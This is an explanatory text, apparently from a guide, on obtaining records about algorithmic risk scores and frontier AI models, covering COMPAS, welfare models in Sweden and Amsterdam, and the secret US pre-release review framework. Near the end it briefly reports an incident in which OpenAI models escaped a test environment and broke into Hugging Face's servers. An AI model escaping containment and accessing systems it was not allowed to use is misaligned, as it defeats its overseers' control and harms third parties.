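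Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. In each group, the score flags 60 percent of the people who will reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags will reoffend. In group A it flags 30 people who will reoffend and 20 who will not. In group B it flags 12 who will and 8 who will not. The score therefore wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in group A who will not reoffend, or 40 percent, and 8 of the 80 in group B, or 10 percent.

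The rates could be made equal by flagging more people in group B who would not reoffend, until 32 of the 80 are wrongly flagged and the rate there is also 40 percent. The score would then flag 44 people in group B, of whom only 12, or 27 percent, would reoffend, so a flag would be much weaker evidence of reoffending there than in group A. Only equal base rates or perfect predictions avoid this conflict.

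The base rates in Broward County were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white ones. Using the white base rate in the formula for Black defendants, and keeping the other two numbers the same, would lower their false positive rate from 45 percent to 27 percent, close to the 23 percent for white defendants. Most of the gap ProPublica found is therefore associated with the difference in base rates.

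The gap can still cause harm. Suppose a higher score adds 30 days to a defendant's time in jail. Among people who would not have reoffended, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white ones would serve the extra time, so the Black defendants would spend about six more days in jail on average. Chouldechova calls this disparate impact and treats it as a question about how courts use a score, which statistics cannot settle. The base rates are also open to doubt, because part of the difference between them may come from whom the police choose to arrest.

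### An error and a guess

ProPublica published its data, and three years later an economist found a mistake in it. The reporters had kept everyone they could follow for two years, and also everyone who reoffended sooner. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) shows that people scored after 1 April 2014 could therefore enter the test only if they reoffended. This wrongly added 998 reoffenders and raised the overall reoffending rate from 36 to 45 percent.

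The correction lowers the predictive value from 63 to 55 percent for Black defendants and from 59 to 49 percent for white ones. It does not change the false positive rates, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and it barely changes the false negative rates. ProPublica's main finding still held. Northpointe had used the same data in its reply and missed the error.

Another of ProPublica's claims is weaker because it depends on how the secret formula works. The reporters ran a regression, which estimates the effect of one trait while holding others constant. It indicated that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of similar age, sex and criminal history. But if COMPAS uses age differently than the regression does, and the two groups differ in age, an effect of age can appear in the regression as an effect of race.

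In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to work out how COMPAS uses age. Northpointe's documentation describes the score as a weighted sum in which only age and age at first arrest lower the result. A person with no criminal history before the current arrest should then have the lowest possible score for that age, and the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line, but the researchers found that the line was bent. They estimated that the lowest scores for violent crime fell by about 0.2 points a year up to age 22 and 0.07 points a year from 22 to 35. After subtracting the age effect, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race. They also found that a model using only age would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

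Rudin and colleagues criticize ProPublica for assuming that the score changes linearly with age. ProPublica's published regression instead sorts defendants into three age bands, but this is also a guess about how age affects the score, and it treats an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old as the same age. Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction of the score lacked data on the 12 questions about work and education and the 10 about drug use, and only Northpointe could have confirmed it. Calculating false positive and false negative rates doesn't require guessing how the score is computed, because it only compares scores with outcomes.

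### Sweden: data from the inspectorate

In Broward County, the reporters could look up outcomes for people with low scores as well as high ones. A welfare agency usually learns whether an application contains a mistake only if it investigates, so it has no outcomes for most of the people its model does not flag. Random checks can provide the missing outcomes, and Sweden had done some.

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, used machine learning to select parents for investigation when they claimed a benefit for staying home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports first asked the agency about its risk scoring in October 2021 and was refused for three years. The agency would not say how many people the model had flagged, saying that fraudsters could use the answer. When the reporters asked for figures they knew the agency had published in its annual reports, it declared them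 confidential.

In 2018 the agency's inspectorate, known as ISF, reported that the model did not treat applicants equally. The reporters requested the data behind that report, and the inspectorate released the dataset that the agency had refused to give them. It covered 6,129 people investigated in 2017, of whom 5,082 had been picked by the model and 1,047 at random, and it recorded whether investigators had found a mistake. The reporters never received the code or the list of variables.

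They used the random cases to estimate the makeup of all 977,730 applicants. For example, 43.94 percent of the random cases were men, which implies about 429,600 male applicants. They then used the share of randomly checked men who had made mistakes to estimate how many male applicants had made none. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged men by that estimate gives the false positive rate for men. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published the results in November 2024. The table gives each group's figure as a multiple of the comparison group's.

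| Comparison | Chance of selection | False positive rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree and a degree | 3.31 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below and above the median | 2.97 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

The multiples compare small chances, because the model selected only about one applicant in 190. For people with a foreign background, little education or a low income, the pattern resembles the COMPAS dispute, because the model wrongly flagged them more often but its flags on them were also more often right. The agency could defend those gaps by pointing to predictive value. It could not defend the gap for women this way, because the random checks did not find that women made more mistakes than men, and the model's flags on women were less often right.

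The agency had written its own test of equal treatment. The test first compares a group's share of the people the model selected with its share of a random sample. The model fails this step for a group if the first share is at least double or at most half the second, or if the two differ by more than 30 percentage points. Men were about 44 percent of the random sample, so a model could select 23 men for every 77 women and still pass. The test checks predictive value only for groups that fail the first step. The model passed the full test on the 2017 data, although it would have failed most ordinary definitions of fairness.

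The outcomes also have a weakness, because investigators recorded mistakes without establishing whether people made them on purpose. The reporters could not combine traits to see, for example, how the model treated women with a foreign background, because the inspectorate had supplied a separate version of the data for each trait, with no way to link them. When the reporters asked for newer data, the agency again cited the risk of gaming. It did not dispute their analysis, but argued that selection is no disadvantage because a human investigator makes the final decision.

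The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025, and its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, lists the Lighthouse Reports article among its reasons. The welfare agency took the model out of use that summer. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case in November without deciding whether the model had been lawful. The welfare agency told Computer Weekly, in *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, that it had stopped using the model so that it could assess it against the EU's AI Act, and that it now receives absence data from employers.

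The agency has since introduced a rule-based risk profile for another benefit, sick pay. Försäkringskassan's *Redovisning av plan för genomförande av uppdrag att förebygga felaktiga utbetalningar* (2026) commits the agency to counting how many of the selected cases contain a wrong payment and how many do not. A requester needs these counts to calculate predictive value, but the plan does not mention comparing groups. This omission is consistent with the Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026), which examined seven agencies, including this one, and found that they rarely base their work to prevent discrimination on an analysis of the risks in their own decisions.

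### Amsterdam: the city runs the tests

Amsterdam released far more. In January 2023 a Lighthouse Reports reporter asked the city for code, documents and data on Smart Check, a model that was to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Lighthouse had fought for more than a year for similar files elsewhere, but Amsterdam complied at once because it had tried hard to build a fair model and was confident that it had succeeded. The model used 15 variables, none of them sex, nationality or age, and was trained on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

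The city withheld only the records of the people it had scored, because European data protection law barred it from sharing them. So the reporters wrote the tests, and city officials ran them on the real data. The officials sent back the number of right and wrong predictions at three stages of the project, broken down by eight traits such as sex, citizenship and parenthood. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the arrangement as the first of its kind that the newsroom knows of.

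The first model flagged 53 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 35 percent of Dutch ones. Among applicants who did not need investigating, it flagged 44 percent of the non-Dutch and 26 percent of the Dutch. But 40 percent of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33 percent of those on non-Dutch ones. As in Florida, each group could claim to be the one treated unfairly. These percentages imply that about 60 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent of Dutch ones needed investigating. Because these base rates differed, no adjustment could have equalised every measure.

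The city had to choose one measure, and it decided that applicants in each group should be equally likely to be wrongly investigated, because such investigations do harm. The first model also failed by that measure, wrongly flagging 17.7 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent of Dutch applicants. The city's caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women.

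City staff then changed how much each past case counted and retrained the model. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the others, and among the remaining cases they did the reverse. Most of the gap by nationality disappeared, but the gap in the share of wrong flags grew, and the model became less fair to full-time parents.

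Between June and August 2023 the city tried the retrained model on all new applications. The bias reversed, with Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more likely than men. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the model led to more, and it was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The reporters blame part of this on a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. The reporters could not explain why the bias reversed, even with access to the model. The city announced in late November 2023 that it was shelving the project.

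When officials run the tests themselves, the requester has to trust the results. The city could have sent wrong or invented numbers, though the reporters saw no sign of that, and the totals largely agreed with the city's internal reports. However, the city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases, and some results differed from its published bias report by more than rounding would explain. A requester who agrees to this kind of testing should ask for the exact code that officials ran and the date of the data they used.

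### What each release can support

The table assumes that the released scores record each person's group.

| Question | Scores alone | Scores with outcomes | Full model without outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system flag some groups more often? | Yes | Yes | Only with realistic cases to run through it |
| When it flags someone, how often is it right? | No | Yes | No |
| How often does it flag people who did nothing wrong? | No | Yes, if outcomes also cover people it did not flag, as in Broward County, or a random sample, as in Sweden | No |
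| Does it find more mistakes than random checks? | No | Yes, with a random sample | No |
| Does a trait by itself raise the score? | No, because groups differ in other ways | Not reliably, because a regression has to guess at the formula | Yes, by changing only that trait, as in Rotterdam |
| What score would an invented person get? | No | Only a rough estimate | Yes |

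## Records requests about advanced AI models

Rotterdam and Amsterdam held the files for their own fraud-detection models, so reporters could request them. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, belong to private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A records request can therefore obtain only what a company has given a government and what officials have written about the company or its models.

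Public records requests can almost never obtain the model file, because officials can test a frontier model by sending it questions while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The officials end up with the answers, their own reports and their correspondence with the company. These records can show what a government knew about the model and what it did with that knowledge, but not how the model works.

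### Which public bodies hold records

In the United States, the main holder of these records is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute. It has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and announced that it had renegotiated the two older ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that developers may provide models with safeguards reduced or removed. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

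| Public body | What it is likely to hold | Main obstacle for a requester |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Testing agreements, assessments, letters to and from developers | National security; companies' confidential information |
| White House cyber and science offices | The federal framework for reviewing models before release | National security; internal deliberation |
| US National Security Agency | Tests of models' hacking ability, and the threshold for federal review | Classification |
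| US Bureau of Industry and Security | Export control orders to AI developers | Secrecy rules in export control law |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests of models before and after release | Information given in confidence; security |
| EU AI Office | Developers' technical documentation and incident reports | Confidentiality article of the AI Act |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of risk assessments | Exempt by statute |

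The UK institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the UK act covers it. It tests models by agreement with developers, not under a legal power. Section 41 of the act exempts information that an authority obtained from someone else if disclosing it would be an actionable breach of confidence. The exemption is absolute, although the courts consider the public interest when they decide whether a breach would be actionable. The exemption applies more clearly to a developer's technical papers than to findings that the institute's officials wrote.

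### A framework that only some companies have read

The largest dispute over frontier model records concerns US government rules. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to create a classified process for deciding which AI models count as "covered frontier models". It also told them to create a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to those models before release, and selected "trusted partners" would also get early access. The order also set up a clearinghouse in which the government and AI companies find and fix software vulnerabilities. The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE.

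The order states that the framework is not a licensing requirement, but events in June made it look less optional. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive, and the company suspended worldwide access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. In late June OpenAI agreed to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

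The administration finished the framework by 1 August and decided not to publish it. Officials went through it with invited companies at meetings on 4 August, and companies outside the process did not learn its contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed at those meetings, reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.

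In Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the text published, and that open-source developers mostly missed the preview. A company that has read the rules can plan a release around them, which gives it an advantage over a smaller competitor that has to guess.

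In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the UK institute will test fewer models before release and hold fewer records worth requesting.

### The request and the lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, sent the same request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Treasury. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) lists six categories of records. Three concern the framework's full text, its legal authority, and the companies taking part or invited. The other three concern GOLD EAGLE's legal authority, its terms for companies, and the companies' names.

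The group left out the classified tests and thresholds, which it had no realistic chance of getting. It also asked for records of how each agency handled the request, including the search terms the agency used and whose files it searched. Other requesters could ask for the same records, which help to show whether a search was adequate.

The group asked the agencies to process its request ahead of others. The federal act allows this when the requester mainly works to inform the public and the public urgently needs information about government activity. Agencies have ten days to decide whether to grant such priority. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the cyber office answered on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office replied that the group had to deliver the request by other means, and the group did so on 25 August.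 The bureau and the Treasury did not answer within the ten days.

Protect Democracy treated the cyber office's reply as a refusal to expedite its request, appealed the next day, and sued all four agencies on 1 September. It asked the federal district court in Washington to order the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and to hand over the records and a Vaughn index by 30 September.

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) gives three reasons for the rush. Legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed them, and a senior official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. New models were already passing through the secret review, and California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. The ongoing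 review of new models seems the strongest reason, because the rules apply again to each release, whatever Congress does.

The science office released 132 pages in mid-September. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) posted pictures of the pages, which are mostly grey redaction boxes, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. He learned almost nothing from them except that Michael Kratsios, who directs the office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussions, as most people would have assumed.

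On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The group dropped its general request for the names of participating companies. The administration refused to produce the key documents despite an agreement the two sides had reached that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

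### Thirty records withheld

On 30 October, twelve weeks after the request, the cyber office wrote on behalf of all four agencies that they had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would not release any of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and its Vaughn index, which the table follows.

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
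|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (another law requires secrecy), 5 (internal and privileged communications) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI developers which trusted partners may have early access, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 (confidential business information) |

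Exemption 1, which covers only properly classified information, is the main obstacle to getting the framework. The executive order classifies the tests but not the framework, and in early August an unnamed White House official implied to Axios that the framework was unclassified, saying this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That remark does not decide the case, because US rules let an agency classify a document even after someone has requested it, if a senior official directs the decision, and judges usually defer to agencies about harm to national security. But the same rules forbid officials to classify information to restrain competition or avoid embarrassment, so Protect Democracy's best question is who classified the seven pages and when.

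The claim under Exemption 3 looks weaker. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the law whose renewal Protect Democracy wanted the public to debate with access to the records. That law bars the government from releasing cyber threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with it. But officials wrote the framework themselves, and a list of approved customers does not describe a threat.

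Exemption 5 should not protect the framework as internal deliberation, because officials have adopted it. The government also claims the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents. But in *Center for Effective Government v. U.S. Department of State* (2013), a federal judge in Washington rejected that privilege for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely. The White House has let outside companies read the framework, so Protect Democracy can make a similar argument if it can overcome the framework's classification.

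The draft order is the record the government is most likely to withhold. It predates the decision and, according to the index, includes discussion of legal authority between the cyber office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It is also the only record the government cites when asked about legal authority. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), opens with the standard reference to the Constitution and the laws of the United States. The public still does not know which statute, if any, the administration relies on.

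The government argues that the trusted partners' names in the emails come from confidential customer lists that the developers submitted. It can cite the May 2026 ruling that let the Tennessee power company withhold a law firm's client list. Protect Democracy can answer that approving a partner is the government's own decision, not information obtained from a company. Even if the names stay secret, the 46 pages of correspondence probably include routine material like the material the same court ordered the power company to release.

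The index contains no record described as terms for GOLD EAGLE, although the narrowed request asked for them. The four agencies may have none. The Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon also launched the clearinghouse but were not among those agencies, so someone else could ask them for the terms.

Every page is secret, but the government's index confirms the framework's title, length and date. The dates of the emails also show that officials were approving partners by 25 June, five weeks before they finished the framework. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

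### Secrecy written into new laws

Protect Democracy can at least make the government defend each exemption before a judge. Some newer AI laws settle the question in advance.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and imposes most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' role. Anyone can read these documents without filing a records request. However, the companies write the documents themselves and may redact what they consider necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity,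 public safety or national security, as long as they describe the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Other documents go only to the state. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The act exempts both kinds of document, along with reports from company whistleblowers, from California's public records act. A requester therefore cannot get them by showing that the supplier's claim is weak or that the public interest is strong.

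Starting in 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of incidents in aggregate form, without company names. Readers can learn from it whether incidents are common, but not which developers have repeated incidents. The exemption covers only the reports, so a requester could still ask for the office's procedures, its budget for this work, the number of reports received each month and any instructions to staff about following them up. It would be useful to know, for example, if the office had investigated only two of forty reports, even without the company names.

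The governor negotiated amendments that brought New York's RAISE Act close to the California model. From 2027, the act will require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. New York will probably resist releasing individual incident reports too, so the new office's own records are a better first request.

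The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to give it technical documentation on request. Article 78 requires officials to keep what they obtain confidential to protect trade secrets, source code, inspections and security. The EU's regulation on public access to documents still applies, so the Commission must weigh commercial interests and the purpose of inspections and audits against any overriding public interest in disclosure.

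It is unclear how the two laws fit together. The Commission will probably cite Article 78 as evidence that disclosure would normally cause harm. The EU courts already let the Commission presume that a whole file is confidential in some fields, such as competition investigations, and it could seek the same treatment for AI files. A requester would have a better chance by asking for one document, such as the AI Office's own letter closing an inquiry, and naming a specific public interest, since a general appeal to transparency failed in the iBorderCtrl case.

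### Candour and its limits

The best argument for these rules is that developers will be more candid if their reports stay confidential. A developer has 15 days to tell California about an incident that it may not yet understand. If competitors, journalists and potential plaintiffs' lawyers can read the report, the developer's lawyers will remove its guesses, which may be what officials most need. Under a voluntary arrangement like CAISI's, a company that fears publication can stop cooperating.

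Security is a separate reason to withhold records. A report on a model tested without its safeguards might describe a method that still works for obtaining dangerous instructions. Foreign intelligence services can also read anything released to a journalist. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) acknowledged the risk that adversaries could steal American technology or poison the data that models use, but urged the White House to keep publishing test results.

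Protect Democracy replies that secrecy makes oversight impossible to check. Congress cannot supervise a programme whose terms it has not seen, and a company refused early access cannot know why. The group's request also raised the possibility that political donations influence which companies the government favours, though it offered no evidence of this. An applicant for trusted partner status cannot rule out that influence without seeing the criteria.

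The complaint contrasts this with a security incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on what went wrong. The same day two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' activity. The incident shows that a company can publish a great deal about a serious failure within six weeks, but not that companies always would, since OpenAI chose to invite the outsiders in.

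The argument that secrecy keeps companies candid applies to the reports they write, but not to a seven-page document that the government wrote and the companies have already read. No company would become less frank because the public learned the criteria for early access. Even for incident reports, the reasons for secrecy weaken once a developer has fixed the flaw, but California's exemption has no expiry date. A fixed delay, like the six months a New York judge set for police crime predictions, would protect candour and security more than it would shield anyone from embarrassment.

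### Narrower requests

Requests have so far revealed more about how officials use advanced models than about how they test them. The clearest success was a request that obtained the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, the former UK technology secretary. Most of what the public knows about government tests comes from reports that agencies chose to publish, such as those the British and American AI safety institutes released in late 2024 on their joint tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model.

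CAISI's files are a promising target, but the Protect Democracy case has barely involved them because the group sent its Commerce Department request to the export control bureau. The testing agreements are a good place to start. Officials negotiated the terms, so a requester can argue, as in the New York case about immigration detention contracts, that the government did not obtain them from the companies. The agreements should also show whether a developer can block publication of a test result.

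Assessments of open models may be easier to get than those of closed ones. Anyone can download an open model, so the center can test it without the developer's cooperation and has less reason to claim it received anything in confidence. The center published evaluations of open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. It could still cite national security, particularly for results about hacking or weapons, but it would have to explain why it had published similar findings before.

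Budd's letter cites press reports that someone had directed the center to stop publishing its findings. A requester could also ask for that instruction, its date and the titles of any finished evaluations that the center has not published. The titles would contain little that a developer could call a trade secret.

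## How medicine, chemicals regulation and platform law open confidential data

For decades before AI developers did the same, drug companies and pesticide makers gave regulators evidence about their products' risks and asked them to keep it secret. Large online platforms resist requests for their data today. Lawmakers and regulators in all three fields have still opened part of the material to outsiders, but they treat trade secrets differently. The EU's medicines agency examines each document and blacks out commercial passages. Chemicals laws in the United States and the EU withdraw protection from whole categories of safety information. EU platform law keeps internal data from the public but lets approved researchers study it.

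| Rule | Who gets access | To what | Main limit | Who settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU medicines agency's publication policy | Anyone who registers | Trial reports from applications to sell a medicine | Redactions; no use in a competitor's application | The agency, then the EU courts |
| US chemicals and pesticide laws | Anyone, but multinational pesticide companies cannot get pesticide studies | Health and safety studies | Manufacturing methods stay secret | The Environmental Protection Agency, then federal courts |
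| EU emissions rule | Anyone | Information that EU bodies hold on emissions into the environment | Other exemptions, such as privacy, still apply | The EU body, then the EU courts |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40(4) | Researchers whom a regulator has approved | A platform's non-public data | Only for research on risks to society in the EU | The regulator in the platform's home country, then its courts |
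| Digital Services Act, Article 40(12) | Researchers, including those at nonprofits | Data already public on the platform | Same purpose; no approval from a regulator | The platform first, then the European Commission or a court |

### The Tamiflu trial reports

In the 2000s governments stockpiled Roche's flu drug Tamiflu in case of a pandemic. Britain alone spent £424 million on it. Officials hoped it would prevent pneumonia and keep people out of hospital, largely because of a 2003 article that pooled ten trials sponsored by Roche. Roche had never published eight of them in full. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, relied on the article in its 2006 review of flu drugs.

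In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that the Cochrane reviewers had not checked the article against the unpublished trials. When they asked Roche for the data, the company wanted them to sign an agreement that would have forbidden them to mention that the agreement existed. They refused and asked the European Medicines Agency, which had recently begun to release trial reports after the European Ombudsman criticised it for withholding reports on two anti-obesity drugs. The agency sent part of the Tamiflu material in 2011. Roche released the rest in 2013, after a long public campaign by the medical journal *BMJ*.

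The reviewers now had the clinical study reports, which can run to thousands of pages and include a trial's plan, methods and tables of side effects. Their 2014 review analysed 20 Tamiflu trials. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 and had no significant effect on hospital admissions. It seemed to reduce pneumonia, but this effect was not significant in the trials that used a detailed diagnostic form. The drug also caused nausea and vomiting.

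The argument continued, but both sides were now working from the trials themselves. In 2015 Joanna Dobson and colleagues, with funding from Roche, pooled data on individual patients and found fewer hospital admissions among people with confirmed flu. A reader of an AI developer's published risk summary, such as the ones California requires, is in much the same position as the Cochrane reviewers in 2006, because nobody outside the developer can tell whether the summary is accurate.

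### When a medicines agency decides to publish

In 2014 the European Medicines Agency adopted a policy of publishing clinical trial reports without waiting for a request, and it put the first ones online in 2016. Companies remove details that could identify patients and propose commercial redactions, which the agency accepts or rejects. Readers must agree not to use the reports to get a competing product approved. Publishing the reports takes staff time, and the agency suspended most publication in late 2018 while it moved from London to Amsterdam, then resumed in 2023.

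Some companies fought releases in court. After PTC Therapeutics obtained conditional approval for a medicine, another drug company asked the agency for a study report from the file (Jacobacci, *CJEU, C-175/18 P*). In November 2015, the agency decided to release the report with redactions. PTC argued that the entire report should have been presumed confidential. The Advocate General, who advises the EU's highest court, also favoured such a presumption, according to the law firm Plesner (2020).

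The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) summarises why the judges disagreed. An agency may presume that a type of document is confidential, but it is free to examine each document instead. A company that objects must identify the passages whose release would harm it and explain how. A general warning that somebody might misuse the data is not enough. The company must do this before the agency decides, because evidence first produced in court comes too late.

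The ruling is more useful to an agency that wants to publish records than to someone requesting them from an agency that doesn't. It would not stop the European Commission from presuming that AI developers' files are confidential. But if the Commission's AI Office chose to release a developer's test report, the developer would have to do much more than mark the report confidential to prevent its release.

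PTC also had reason to worry about competitors, since one of them had made the request. For several years after a drug is approved, EU law bars makers of generic copies from relying on the original company's trial data. A competitor can read the report but cannot use it as a shortcut to the EU market, though drug companies fear it could in countries with weaker rules. No comparable rule would protect an AI developer from a competitor that copied its methods.

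### Safety studies without trade secret protection

US chemicals law gives officials less discretion. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency cannot treat a health and safety study of a chemical on the market as a trade secret, apart from passages that reveal how a company makes the chemical or the proportions of a mixture. The federal pesticide law has a similar rule for studies of registered pesticides.

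Monsanto challenged the pesticide rule, and the Supreme Court decided the case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, in 1984. The justices agreed that a trade secret can be property, so the government must pay if it takes one. But a company that submits studies knowing that the government may publish them accepts publication as a condition of permission to sell. Monsanto could claim compensation only for studies it had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality.

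For AI, this reasoning implies that lawmakers who want test results to be public should say so before developers submit them, because changing the rules later could be expensive. The bargain is also harder to apply in countries where developers need no permission to sell their systems. A US developer that voluntarily hands over test results gets no licence in return.

A company can also undermine the rule by hiding what it tested. US chemical companies often claimed that a substance's name was confidential, so the public could read a study without knowing which chemical it covered. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would generally reject such claims. A test report on an AI model would be just as hard to use if the developer removed the model's version number.

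Under Article 6(1) of EU Regulation 1367/2006, the public interest in information on emissions into the environment automatically outweighs a company's commercial interests. Heidi Hautala and three other Green members of the European Parliament used this rule to seek company studies on whether glyphosate, the active ingredient in many weedkillers, causes cancer. The European Food Safety Authority had considered the studies when the EU was reviewing glyphosate's approval, but refused to release parts of them. According to Greens/EFA's *ECJ ruling a victory in the fight for health* (2019), the companies that objected included Monsanto and Cheminova.

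The General Court (2019) considered whether a cancer study is information about emissions. It held that the public has an interest in knowing what enters the environment and how it could affect the environment, according to a summary of the judgments on the European Ombudsman's website (2019). The court annulled the refusal to disclose the study, along with a refusal to give the researcher Anthony Tweedale toxicity studies. Agriculture XPRT quotes its conclusion that the authority could not rely on commercial interests at all, so, unlike the judges in the BOSCO case, the court did not have to weigh those interests against the public interest in disclosure.

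Outsiders had already used data that the authority released before the ruling. Christopher Portier, a US scientist who also advised lawyers suing over glyphosate, reported in 2017 that the regulators had overlooked increases in tumours. The European agencies rejected his analysis, and the EU renewed glyphosate's approval in 2023. The release did not change the decision, but it let a critic make a specific claim that the agencies had to answer. Since 2021 the food authority has published most safety studies when a company applies for approval. Companies must also register studies when they commission them, which makes it harder to quietly drop one because of a bad result.

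A similar rule for government AI could open data on a system's effects on people, such as how often it wrongly flags them, while keeping the code and model file protected. Under such a rule, the British welfare department could not have withheld its model's error rate on commercial grounds. But the department cited the risk of fraud, so lawmakers would have to override that objection too.

### How researchers apply for a platform's internal data

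The EU's Digital Services Act has its strictest rules for online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(4) lets "vetted" researchers study these companies' non-public data to investigate systemic risks, such as threats to elections or the spread of illegal content. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure:

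1. The platform publishes a catalogue of its data. Researchers may also ask for data that the catalogue omits.
2. The researchers apply through an EU website. They must belong to a research organisation, declare their independence from commercial interests, disclose their funding and promise to publish their results free of charge. They must also explain why they need the data and how they will protect it.
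3. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides within 80 working days, or later if it gives reasons for the delay.
4. If it approves, the regulator sends the platform a "reasoned request" that states which data to provide, how, and for how long.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and the regulator has 15 days to answer.
6. A platform that is still unhappy can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline, and if mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands.

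These steps take nearly eight months if everyone uses the full time allowed, not counting any lawsuit. In Ireland, a platform that thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data may have to appeal as soon as it receives the request, according to a law firm's guide on Mondaq.

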